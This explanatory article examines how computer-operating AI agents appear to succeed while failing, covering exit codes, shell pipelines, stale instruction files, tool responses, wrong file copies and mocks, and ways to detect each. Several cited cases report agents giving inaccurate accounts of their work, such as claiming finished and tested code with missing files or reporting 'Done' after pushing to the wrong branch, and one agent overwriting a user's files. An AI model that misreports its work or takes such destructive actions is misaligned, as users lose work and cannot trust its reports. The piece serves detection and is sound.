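# How AI agents that operate a computer can fail while appearing to succeed, and how to detect it

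## How an agent acts on a computer and learns what happened

An AI agent that operates a computer is a language model working in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button, then reads the result and chooses the next action, until it writes a closing message to the person who set the task. Programmers use such agents to write and repair software, and other people use them to handle email, shopping and payments through a browser. People who delegate work to an agent seldom follow each step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for software developers, the agent's own report often becomes the main account of what changed.

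An agent can fail at its task even when the command ends without an error, a confirmation page appears, and the closing message reads "Done". Most kinds of false success occur because the model receives little information about the computer's actual state while it works.

### The loop

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but it cannot run anything. *From model to agent*, an engineering article from OpenAI (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), explains that a model "using a tool" only proposes a tool call, which is a structured request for one action that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the command to run. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and passes the result back to the model as text or an image.

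Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In outline it runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note naming the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a tool call or a message to the user.
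3. If the response is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle returns to step 2.
4. If the response is a message, the loop stops and the user can type again.

Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message ends the loop whether or not the file exists, because nothing in step 4 checks for it. The sample code in *Computer use tool*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude, has the same property. Its loop ends when the model requests no further action, and a comment beside that line reads "No more tool use; task complete". (The sample also stops after ten rounds, to limit costs.) Both harnesses determine completion from the conversation, without checking the state of the computer.

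The model writes any text that accompanies a tool call before the result exists. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which checks agents' reports against records of what the agents did, therefore counts the output of code as known to the model no earlier than the turn after the code runs. In long sessions, the prompt eventually outgrows the model's input limit. The harness then replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction, and the model continues from that.

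### What comes back

After a shell command, the model receives some or all of the text that the command printed, usually with an exit code, a number that by convention is zero for success. In OpenAI's hosted shell, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the model sets a cap on each command's output, and the system keeps the beginning and the end and marks the cut between them. If a test run prints forty pages and the cap is 1,000 characters, the model won't see an error on page twenty unless it requests that part of the output.

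Anthropic gives Claude 17 tools for operating a computer through its screen, including left click, typing, screenshot and zoom. Only screenshot and zoom have to return an image. According to the documentation, the text "OK" is a sufficient reply to a click, and the sample code returns "clicked at" followed by coordinates copied from the model's own request. Such a reply confirms that the harness handled the click, but does not show how the application responded. The harness returns an error if an action cannot run at all, but a click on the wrong button runs and produces the normal reply. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes proceeds as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and judge the result.

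AI Engineer's reference guide *Computer Use* points out that a screenshot records only the visible region of a window, and that a form field can display a new value before the application has saved it. Some harnesses also give the model a structured description of the page, with the role and value of each control. This can be more precise than the screenshot, but it may not show what the server has stored either. The page can also change after any observation. For example, an advertisement that loads late can push a button down after the screenshot, so a correctly aimed click lands on something else.

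The user cares about the end state, meaning what the files, databases, accounts and services contain after the run. The agent receives only what a command printed or a screen displayed at one moment, not the end state itself. It can check again, for instance by reloading a saved record after changing it. This check, called a read-back, is far better evidence than an "OK", but it still covers only one part of the system at one time.

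A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Even a complete trajectory may not show whether the task succeeded, because the agent may never have made the call that would have revealed it.

### Signal, change, outcome and report

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and a bug puts the wrong due date on some invoices. A developer at the company asks an agent to fix the bug, test the fix, push it, and post a notice from the company's account on a social network. (Pushing a change uploads it to the repository, the shared store of code that colleagues work from and the company uses to build its product.) The agent finds the faulty function and edits it, runs the tests, pushes the change, opens a browser, types the notice and clicks the button to post it. Then it writes, "I fixed the due-date bug, ran the tests, pushed the fix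 and posted the notice."

People tend to confuse four things in a case like this. The first is the signal an action returns, such as an exit code, a line of text or a banner on a page. The second is the change the action made, if any. The third is the outcome the developer wanted, which usually involves more than that change. The fourth is the agent's report, which may be the only one of the four that the developer reads.

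| Step | Signal | Change | Outcome the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The editing tool confirms a replacement | Some lines in one file differ | Invoices carry the right due date |
| Test | The test command ends with exit code zero | Perhaps none, perhaps a log file | The tests exercised the edited function and would have caught the bug |
| Push | The command prints that it updated a branch, a named line of development | That branch now contains the fix | The branch from which the company builds its product contains the fix |
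| Post | The page displays a confirmation | A notice exists under some account | Customers can read the notice under the company's name |

The agent's report, "I pushed the fix", covers all four rows in one sentence, and its wording doesn't show whether it is based on the signal or the outcome. An agent can easily write this after seeing only the signal, but the developer will naturally read it as a statement about the outcome.

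Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction with a travel booking. An agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also distinguishes an order that the shop has accepted from a confirmation page that only appeared on the screen. Sometimes the result the user wants comes several steps after the agent's action. AI Engineer gives the example of a customer-support ticket in Zendesk, a help-desk program. A user who asks the agent to "tell the customer" something wants the customer to receive the message. A fresh view of the ticket can show that the agent's comment is there, but not that Zendesk generated an email to the customer, and a record of that email would not show that the customer received it.

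A postcondition defines the intended outcome as a statement about the end state that must be true if the agent did the task. For the push, it might be that the branch the company builds from contains the new version of the function. For the notice, it might be that the latest post on the company's account announces the fix. Both statements refer to a particular branch or account, which an exit code of zero does not. A read-back can then test each statement, provided that it fetches the right branch or account.

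Writing a good postcondition is hard because requests leave things out. The developer said "push it" without saying where. Anthropic reports a similar difficulty in tests of agents: if a task asks for a script without giving a location, and the test checks only one folder, an agent can fail just because it saved the script elsewhere. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for, and the test marked it as a failure. So a check against the end state is only as good as the description of what the user wanted. The person or program writing the check may get that description wrong, but that is no reason to fall back on the signal.

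### Where the example can go wrong

Each step can fail in a different way. While editing, the agent may work from a version of the function that a colleague has since changed. The tests may fail while the command still returns zero, because the script that runs them returns the exit code of a later command. Or the tests may pass, but on an older installed copy of the program that lacks the edit. While tidying the folder before pushing, the agent may delete a settings file it mistook for a leftover. In the browser, the developer may still be logged in to a personal account, so the notice appears under the developer's own name.

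The remaining failures occur in the agent's closing message. The agent may report that all the tests passed when the trajectory shows that it ran only three. Or every sentence in the report may be true, but the report may omit that the fix hasn't reached customers because it is still waiting for a colleague's approval.

In a real session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the developer wanted the work in an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge one specific branch, and the agent had pushed to a different branch in a different repository. The tests had passed and the push had succeeded, but the work never reached the pull request.

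### False success

False success is a claim or signal of completion when the end state shows that the agent did not do the task. The term comes from Advani (2026), whose *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* applies it to a mismatch between what an agent claims and what the system contains. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. It makes sense to include signals as well as claims when the agent operates a computer, because another program may act on an exit code without anyone reading a report.

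The definition excludes two related cases. In what Advani calls an honest failure, the agent does not finish the task and tells the user so. In a "corrupt success", a term he takes from other researchers, the agent reaches the right end state but breaks a rule along the way. For example, an agent might bypass the company's code review to push the due-date fix. A check of the repository alone would pass this unless the requirement included the review.

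The definition of false success compares the agent's claim with the end state and does not depend on what the agent meant to do. Although Zhang and colleagues study deception, they also assess "observable reporting rather than the agent's subjective intent", and they do not count a failure against an agent that reports it faithfully. Some of their categories require evidence that the model had already received the fact it left out. False success does not require this, so an agent that pushes to the wrong branch and reports success has produced one even if it never received any output suggesting the mistake.

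*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more narrowly, as goal-directed behavior in which an agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Applying that definition requires some evidence of why the agent wrote what it did, which is often hard to determine from a trajectory. The reason may matter a good deal for the remedy, since a misleading script and a model that tends to overstate its work need different fixes. But the developer doesn't need to know the reason to find out that customers still receive invoices with the wrong date.

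An agent can also complete a task but report the result incorrectly. Yang and colleagues treat task success and report accuracy as separate properties, since an agent can also describe unfinished work accurately. In one of their cases, an agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10. A check of the end state that looked only for the four files would have missed the error. Detecting it also requires comparing the report with the record of what the agent did and observed.

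## Exit codes and tool messages that signal success after a failure

In the due-date example, the test command ended with exit code zero. That exit code may describe only the last of several commands, which may have done nothing except print the end of an error message. The developer would still take it to mean that the tests passed, and a script that releases the fix to customers would act on it automatically. Tools and web services can mislead in the same way by returning "Created file" or an empty list of results after an operation has failed.

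### What an exit code means

A shell is a program that reads lines of text and runs the commands in them. Many agents reach the computer through Bash, a common shell. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, describes an exit code as a number from 0 to 255 that the shell obtains from the operating system when a command ends. Because only zero counts as success, programmers have many numbers left for the different things that can go wrong. Bash gives a few of these numbers a fixed meaning. It returns 127 if it cannot find a command, 126 if it finds the command but cannot execute it, and 128 plus N if the command ended on a fatal signal with the number N. (A signal is a short message from the operating system that interrupts a program.)

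Otherwise, the author of each program decides which number to return and when. Zero therefore means that the program met its author's definition of success, which for some common programs might differ from what an agent or its user expects.

| Command | Purpose | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sed` | Replaces text | 0 | The command ran, whether or not it found anything to replace |
| `curl` | Fetches a web address | 0 | The server answered, even if the answer was a 404 "not found" page. With the `--fail` option, curl returns 22 for such a page |
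| `grep` | Searches for text | 1 | No line matched. A real error gives 2 |
| `diff` | Compares files | 1 | The files differ. A real error gives 2 |
| `robocopy` | Copies folders on Windows | 1 | It copied files successfully. Codes of 8 and above mean that some copying failed |

Suppose the agent uses sed to change `due_days = 30` to `due_days = 14`, but the file contains `due_days=30`, without the spaces. Sed finds no match, leaves the file unchanged and still returns zero, the code for success. Searching the file for the new text would reveal the failure. Grep, diff and robocopy can return non-zero codes when nothing has gone wrong, so an agent that treats every such code as an error may try to repair something that works.

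### How a shell loses a failure

Agents often put several commands on one line. The shell returns a single exit code for the whole line, and its rules for choosing that code can produce a success code even when one of the commands failed.

A pipe, written as a vertical bar, sends the output of one command into another. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, Bash by default returns the exit code of the last command in the pipeline. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, a script exits with code 5, but the pipeline returns zero, which signals success, because `grep` found a match in the script's output. Agents commonly pipe long test logs through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, to save space in the model's input. `tail` returns zero if it prints those lines, even when they show that tests failed.

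Commands separated by semicolons run one after another, and here too the last one determines the exit code, as GNU's *3.2.4 Lists of Commands* explains. The line `pytest; echo finished` runs a set of Python tests and then prints a word, so it returns zero even if every test fails, because the printing succeeded. With `pytest && echo finished`, the shell prints the word only if the tests return zero, and otherwise returns their nonzero code. The operator `||` runs the second command only if the first fails. Programmers sometimes add `|| true` to keep a script going past an unimportant error, but the line then returns zero whether or not the command before it failed.

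Bash scripts follow the same rule and normally return the exit code of the last command they ran. If a test script ends by deleting its temporary files, it returns the deletion's exit code, which can be zero even if the tests failed. If the agent ends a command with `&`, the shell starts it in the background and returns zero without waiting for it. A web server started this way can crash after the agent has already received a zero.

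Some cases are harder to spot because the line seems to contain only one command. A script may use `export`, which makes a value available to other programs, to store the output of an inner command, as in `export VERSION="$(get_version)"`. *SC2155*, a documentation page for the shell script checker ShellCheck, warns that this line returns the exit code of `export` and discards that of `get_version`. A plain assignment without `export` returns the inner command's exit code, as Oregon State University's *Exit Status* explains, so the fix is to assign the value on one line and export it on the next.

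A Bash script can continue after an error even under strict settings. The blog post *Why is set -eu not working?* (2024) shows a script that begins with `set -euo pipefail`, a common line that tells Bash to stop at errors and undefined variables and to detect failures within pipelines. When the script uses an undefined variable inside an `export`, Bash prints an error message but runs the rest of the script.

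A command can also return zero because it had nothing to do. Under POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells follow, a loop over an empty list returns zero, and so does an `if` statement when none of its branches runs. Suppose a script builds a list of test files and runs each one in a loop. If the step that builds the list fails and leaves it empty, the loop runs no tests and still returns zero.

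An agent can also miss a failure by discarding the error message. Programs usually have two output channels, one for results and one for errors, and adding `2>/dev/null` to a command discards anything sent to the error channel. This doesn't change the exit code, but if the agent also pipes the command into `tail`, it can lose both the exit code and the error message.

### A test command that ran no tests

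Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured how this happens in practice. Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, this file gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. On 14 July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They later edited the instruction file twice but left the old command in it.

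The researchers planted a small bug in pyflow by reversing a condition, which made one test fail, and asked an agent to fix it. The agent easily fixed the bug, then checked its work with the command from the instruction file. That command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agent had piped the output through tail, which printed the error message and returned zero, so the harness recorded a successful call. The agent needed two more attempts before it ran tests that checked the fix. When the researchers corrected the path in the instruction file, the agent needed only one call to check the fix.

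The full experiment used one outdated instruction from each of three projects: pyflow's test command, a pointer to a file in cog (which packages machine-learning models), and a procedure for adding a component in aghub. The researchers wrote 22 bug-fixing tasks and ran each with the instruction left outdated, corrected, or removed. Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did each task five to seven times under each condition in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for a total of 732 runs.

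| Instruction | Runs with the outdated version that used the old path | Bugs fixed with the outdated version | Bugs fixed with the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| File location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |

Agents used an outdated path when the task led them to it. Every pyflow task ended with running tests, so nearly every agent used the test command. None of the cog tasks required the file whose location was wrong.

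In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code did not mark any of these calls as an error. Every run that used the command piped it through `tail` or `head`, which print only the last or first lines of output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. This never happened in the 40 runs with the corrected command. Harnesses can catch a missing folder when the failure reaches them. In the aghub runs, Claude Code flagged the missing folder in 20 of 24 Haiku runs and 13 of 31 Sonnet runs.

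The outdated command did not change how often the agents fixed the bug. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same patch, whichever version of the instruction they had. The agents mostly recovered because the output still showed the failure. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the first failed call reported that pytest could not find the folder and had run no tests, and the model then found the right folder. Haiku made the failure harder to see by discarding standard error in 16 of its 38 runs with the old path. All 40 Sonnet runs and 36 of those 38 Haiku runs eventually ran tests from somewhere else, but the other two Haiku runs never did.

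In the experiment, the agents usually corrected the false signal before finishing, though Sonnet made more tool calls, averaging 7.8 per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they added it after settling their study plan, and the difference was no longer statistically clear once they adjusted for the number of estimates. They could not detect a difference for Haiku, whose runs varied too much. Deleting the outdated line did not reduce Sonnet's calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

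The agents also didn't edit an instruction file in any run, and none of their final reports suggested correcting the outdated line. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 reports where the task had named the faulty function, but in none of the 20 where the task was vaguer. It had usually run into the problem while checking its fix in the first group, and while reproducing the bug in the second.

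The unchanged success rate is not very reassuring, because the tasks were mostly small bugs that the projects' own tests could detect, and both models came from one company and ran in one harness. More importantly, the recovery depended on a model reading the text. A program that checks only exit codes would have accepted the empty test run. Mehtiyev and colleagues make a similar point about research on agents. A study that counts every test command as a check would also count the empty run.

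### Pipefail and the number of tests

Bash's `pipefail` setting addresses the problem with pipes. When an agent or harness turns it on with `set -o pipefail`, a pipeline returns zero only if every command in it returned zero. Otherwise, it returns the code of the rightmost command that failed. In the pyflow case, Claude Code would have received pytest's non-zero code despite the pipe into `tail`, and could have acted on it.

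The `pipefail` setting is old, but not every shell has it. *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks's request to include it in POSIX, traces it to the ksh93 shell in 1998. Herbert Xu later added it to the dash shell in a change titled *jobs*, so older copies of dash don't have it. Dash is the default `/bin/sh` on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, so a harness that runs commands through `/bin/sh` there may be using dash instead of Bash.

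Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest pipefail as a safeguard, though they did not test it, and caution that it does not help when the agent hides the error. Whether that is true depends on how the agent hides it. If the agent discards the error output, the message is lost but the exit code stays the same, so with pipefail the call would still count as failed. If the agent adds `|| true` or `; echo finished` to the end of the line, the line returns a success code even with pipefail. Pipefail also does not catch a failure inside an `export`.

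Pipefail can also create false failures, particularly with head, which, unlike tail, can exit before reading all its input. If the earlier command tries to write more after head exits, Linux sends it signal 13 because nothing is reading its output. If that signal ends the command, its exit code is 141 (128 plus 13). Pipefail then makes the whole line return 141 instead of head's zero, even though the agent may have received exactly the lines it wanted.

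A harness shouldn't always ignore code 141, though. If the earlier command only had to print a list, stopping it early does no harm. But if it was updating a thousand customer records and printing a line for each, the signal may have stopped it partway through. If it did, 141 indicates a real failure, and without pipefail the agent would have received a misleading zero.

A safer method avoids the pipe. The script saves the full output to a file, stores the exit code before running anything else, and only then prints the part that the model needs:

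```
pytest tests/analysis/ifds > test.log 2>&1
code=$?
tail -n 20 test.log
exit "$code"
```

The model gets 20 lines of the log, the harness gets pytest's own exit code, and the full log is available to both. If the agent has already used a pipe, it can read each command's exit code from Bash's `PIPESTATUS` variable, but only before it runs anything else.

None of this helps if the test program itself returns zero after running nothing, or if a loop had no files to test. So the agent or harness should also check that at least one test ran, not counting tests that the program found but skipped. Mehtiyev and colleagues propose a version of this check, in which an agent treats "no tests ran" as a failure. Checking the count would have caught all 19 of Sonnet's empty first checks. However, a single unrelated test is enough to bring the count above zero. If the developer knows that the billing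 code has 40 tests, it is much better to check the count against 40 than against zero.

### Success messages from tools and web services

Agents also use tools that return no exit code, such as a file editor built into the harness or a connection to an online database. With these tools, the agent has to rely on whatever the programmer chose to return. Many web services can send an error message in a response whose HTTP status indicates success. Even curl with its `--fail` option returns exit code zero for such a response, because the option checks only the status. To catch the error, the agent or harness has to check the response's contents for the value it needs, such as the number of the new booking.

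*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's report about Google's coding application Antigravity, describes a possible case. The application displayed changes to seven files, the user clicked "Accept all", and the agent reported that the work was finished and tested. But the user searched the whole computer and found neither of the two new test files, and the project's history contained no matching change. The agent later said that its file-writing tool had returned "Created file" when the file was only a proposal awaiting the user's approval.

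A tool could plausibly signal success too early in this way, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from the agent, which had just invented test results, and it doesn't account for the files still being missing after the user had accepted them. The missing files are better evidence than the agent's explanation because the user checked the disk directly.

A tool can also work as designed and still return less than the agent needs. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looks for such cases in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that lets agents use scientific databases. The agent calls a wrapper, a small program written for agents. The wrapper then calls the database's API, the interface that the database offers to other programs, and the answer travels back the same way. The paper counts a call as a silent failure when it appears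 successful, the information returned is inadequate for the task, and the agent and user get no warning of the gap.

The researchers sampled 63 databases and other resources. For each, an AI agent compared the website, the documentation and the wrapper to find places where information might get lost. They then had a second agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answer ordinary questions that would expose each suspected gap. They repeated each test with further questions, four if the first attempt failed and two otherwise. Two authors checked the results by hand for 15 of the resources, which covered 198 test cases.

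They confirmed 91 failures, 52 at the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data was the most frequent problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. The agent misinterpreted something in only five cases, and four involved poor error handling or a false declaration of success.

The researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem, and they warn against treating the proportions as representative, so the 46 percent figure does not estimate how often calls to scientific tools fail silently. Many of the 91 cases also involve a missing feature, such as an analysis that the website offers and the API does not, rather than a call that went wrong. The audit's examples are more useful than its proportions, and several show how an agent could turn a valid response into a false statement.

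One wrapper for ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, returned a success status and an empty list for a study without posted results. The website states that no results are posted, but an agent that receives only an empty list can't tell whether there are no results or the query failed to find them. In another test, the researchers asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", a reference to a US law on reporting trials. The agent searched for the whole phrase instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got nothing back. It could easily then report that no such studies exist. One way to test an empty result is to run the same kind of search for something that the database certainly contains. If that also returns nothing, the problem is in the search.

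Truncated results cause a similar problem. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but its wrapper returns at most 1,000 per search. If the wrapper doesn't warn that results are missing, an agent may describe the 1,000 records as the full set, and any count or average based on them will be wrong. Singh and colleagues call this "silent amplification", because a harmless limit in one layer becomes a false claim in the next. They observed that the agent generally told the user about obvious errors, such as an unavailable service, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete. An agent can check by comparing the number of records it received with the total the database gives for the search, or by requesting the next page. If the database gives no total, a round number of records, such as exactly 1,000, is a reason to request more.

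### Files moved into a folder that may never have existed

A false signal does more harm when the next action depends on it. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, lost files while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He described the incident in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, published under the name anuraag2601. Slashdot reports that he had asked the agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", but then couldn't find the folder on his desktop.

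The agent searched for the files several times and then told Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later move commands as successful. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a series of moves that reportedly overwrote all but one of the files.

The loss of all but one file fits how move commands commonly work. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing exists at the destination, the command gives the file the name intended for the folder. The next file then receives the same name and replaces the first, and so on until only the last file remains. Each move can return zero because each one follows the command's rules.

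The reason the folder was missing is less certain. The "silent" failure is the agent's own guess, made afterwards and qualified with "likely", not a cause it read from a log. The command may have returned a misleading success or an error that the agent overlooked. Either way, the agent could have caught the problem by listing the new folder before moving anything into it, or by moving one file and confirming that it had arrived. On Linux, ending the destination with a slash would also have made the move command fail if the folder didn't exist.

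### When the work succeeded but the signal says it failed

Exit codes can also signal failure after a success. *When Exit Codes Lie* (Bob, 2026), a post on an autonomous agent project's blog, describes a session that chose a task, committed two fixes to the project's history and pushed them to the shared repository. The harness then ended with exit code 126, apparently because something went wrong during shutdown, and the monitoring system recorded a failure.

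A wrong entry like this can affect later work, because the project used the outcomes of past sessions to choose the next combination of harness and model. A harness that often ended with an error would get less work even if its work was good. Bob fixed this by counting the new commits after each session. If there was at least one and the session hadn't run out of time, the system changed the exit code to zero and kept the original for later investigation.

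This is an improvement, but Bob goes too far in calling the commit log "the truth". The check counts commits on the agent's own computer, so it would pass a session that committed a fix but failed to push it. It would also pass a session that committed the wrong change. A check meant to correct false failures can therefore report false successes. To correct the record, the system would have to test the task's postcondition, for example by confirming that the shared branch contains the fix.

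A false failure does more direct damage when the agent or harness tries again. Suppose the agent in the due-date example clicks the button to post the notice, and the social network publishes it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and posts the notice again. Customers see it twice, and if the action had been a payment, the company would have paid twice. Both signals were accurate in a narrow sense, since the first request ended in an error and the second succeeded.

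Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Writing fixed text to a named file is idempotent, but adding a line to the end of a file, posting a notice or sending money usually isn't. *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, an engineer's account of a failed coding task, notes that starting over is reasonable only when the agent's changes are idempotent and the delay is acceptable.

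Resuming an agent from where it stopped can also lead to a false report of success, as the same engineer found. His agent worked in a temporary copy of the project and had instructions not to commit anything until the tests passed. It reached its step limit before writing the tests, so it had committed nothing when the system deleted the copy. When he resumed the task, the agent received a fresh copy of the project and a to-do list that was almost complete. It postponed one item, ticked off the last one and reported success on a branch that contained no changes.

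He changed the system to commit unfinished work when a task fails and to keep the temporary copy for inspection. He also told the resumed agent to compare the to-do list with the contents of the branch before continuing. To prevent the duplicate notice in the same way, the agent only has to reload the company's page and look for the post before it clicks again.

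## Tests and commands that check the wrong file, copy or version

Suppose the agent fixing the due-date bug runs the billing tests without a pipe, all 40 pass, and the exit code of zero comes from pytest itself. That result still covers only the code that pytest loaded, which may not be the code the agent edited. A developer's computer often holds several copies of the same program, such as the source files, an installed package, a compiled build and a server that has been running since yesterday.

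A check run on the wrong file, copy or version is hard to notice because its result is true of whatever it examined. The agent or the developer then makes the mistake of applying that result to something else.

### Relative paths and second copies

A relative path such as `tests/billing` starts from the shell's current folder, so the same command can read different files depending on where it runs. An absolute path such as `/work/invoicing/tests/billing` starts from the top of the disk and always refers to the same place. Harnesses differ in whether a change of folder carries over to the next tool call. If the agent runs `cd` in one call and `pytest` in the next, the tests may run in the folder where the session began.

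Running a command from the wrong folder often produces an obvious error. *BuildBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents compile open-source software, describes an agent that ran the build tool cmake from the wrong folder. Cmake stopped with an error because the file it needed was in the `src` subfolder. This error doesn't appear if the wrong folder happens to contain a file with the right name.

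Developers deliberately create several copies of a project when they run several agents on it. Anthropic recommends giving each session its own git worktree, a separate folder with its own files and branch that shares the project's history with the main copy. The same relative path then leads to a different copy of a file in each worktree. If an agent edits a file in its worktree but runs the tests in the main copy, it is testing code without its edit.

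Harnesses can block some of these mix-ups. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code stops a session in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main copy or running Bash commands there. But it does not track where a shell command writes, so `cp` can still put a file in the main copy. Running two sessions in one folder is no safer, because one agent may change the files while the other is testing them.

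### A change of folder that did nothing

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by command-line agents to see how they go wrong over the course of a run. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where automated tests score the final state of the machine. The runs combined three agent programs (OpenHands, MiniSWE and Terminus2) with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

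Human annotators, working from a draft by another model, marked three points in the 1,184 failed runs. A step is one round of the agent's loop.

| Point | Definition | Median step | Step in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the eventual failure, not necessarily the first mistake | about 7 | 2 |
| Loss of recovery | The point after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 | 6 |
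| First visible sign | The first observable evidence that something had gone wrong, in runs that had any | about 16 | 23 |

The annotators chose these points in hindsight, and "loss of recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, even if it could have. Differences between the medians also don't describe a typical run. The median gap between the decisive error and the loss of recovery was only one step.

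In the example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and change to its folder. The command printed nothing, which the agent took as success, but the shell was still in `/app`, outside the repository. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page of the site. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when `git add -A` failed with "not a git repository".

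The `cd` may well have succeeded, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as failing silently. The command passed the search result to `dirname`, which returns the folder part of a path, and then changed to that folder. If the search found nothing, `dirname` would have returned a dot, meaning the current folder, and `cd .` returns zero without changing folders. It is harder to explain why no error appeared at step 6, where the agent ran two more git commands. Git would normally have reported the missing repository immediately, so perhaps the harness lost the message.

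Either way, the agent could have found the mistake at step 3 by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, or `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, which prints the top folder of the current repository. The agent could probably still have moved the pages at step 23, but by then it had used most of the run working on them.

Acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment was the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7 percent. This category covers much more than wrong folders, so the figure doesn't show how often agents work in the wrong place. The study also found that in 92 percent of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37 percent of failed runs. An agent in the wrong folder may get no error signal, so it has to check its location without waiting for one.

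### Installed packages, old builds and running servers

A test run from the right folder can still load code from somewhere else. When a Python test imports a package, Python searches a list of folders and loads the first match. The command `pip install .` copies the project's code into a separate folder for installed packages. If the source files are in a subfolder that Python does not search, the tests load the installed copy, so edits to the source do not affect the tests.

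An editable install, `pip install -e .`, makes Python load the source files directly. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, has an agent prepare its test environments and tells it to prefer this kind of setup to "a detached packaged copy".

With compiled programs, an agent can also end up testing an old build. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, warn agents that a build can succeed but still contain the old code, because it does not always recompile the part that was edited. They tell agents to check the finished program for a name that the edit introduced. Running plain `bun` doesn't check the new build, since it starts the copy already installed on the computer. *AuraForge* (2026), a system that prepares training tasks for coding agents, deletes old build files and rebuilds before it runs tests that depend on them.

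A server usually loads its code when it starts, so replacing the files on disk doesn't change a server that is already running. In session r4587, one of the real developer sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". But the health result showed an older commit (a saved version of the project). Later checks found that the healthy service was still the old process, without the fix, and that the new build had not yet started.

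### Mocks in place of the real service

A mock stands in for another program or service and returns prepared replies, so that tests run quickly and don't send real emails or payments. A test that passes with a mock shows only how the code behaves when it receives those replies, and the real service might send different ones.

In session r5260, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested its startup with a mock client instead of any of OpenCode's actual services. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user tried it.

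*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks than other contributors to the same kind of work. That doesn't show that their tests miss more bugs. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on networked games, found that narrower tests can miss failures. Of 493 submissions that passed every test of individual parts and their combinations, 209 failed at least one end-to-end test, which checks the complete system. The share is probably lower for ordinary business software, where less depends on computers staying synchronised.

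Tests can also bypass the part that matters without using a mock. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) counted 140 tests that Claude had written across the listed features of an app whose main purpose was posting. None of them submitted a post the way a user would. A helper function sent posts straight to the server so that other tests could like or bookmark them. Those tests could still have passed if the post button had stopped working.

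An application's fallback output can also make a failed call look successful. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that built more than 15 applications with coding agents, describes a journal app with a button that summarises the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder key for the outside service, so the call failed and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A test that only checked that text appeared after the click would pass. The test could catch this failure by submitting two very different entries and checking each summary against its entry.

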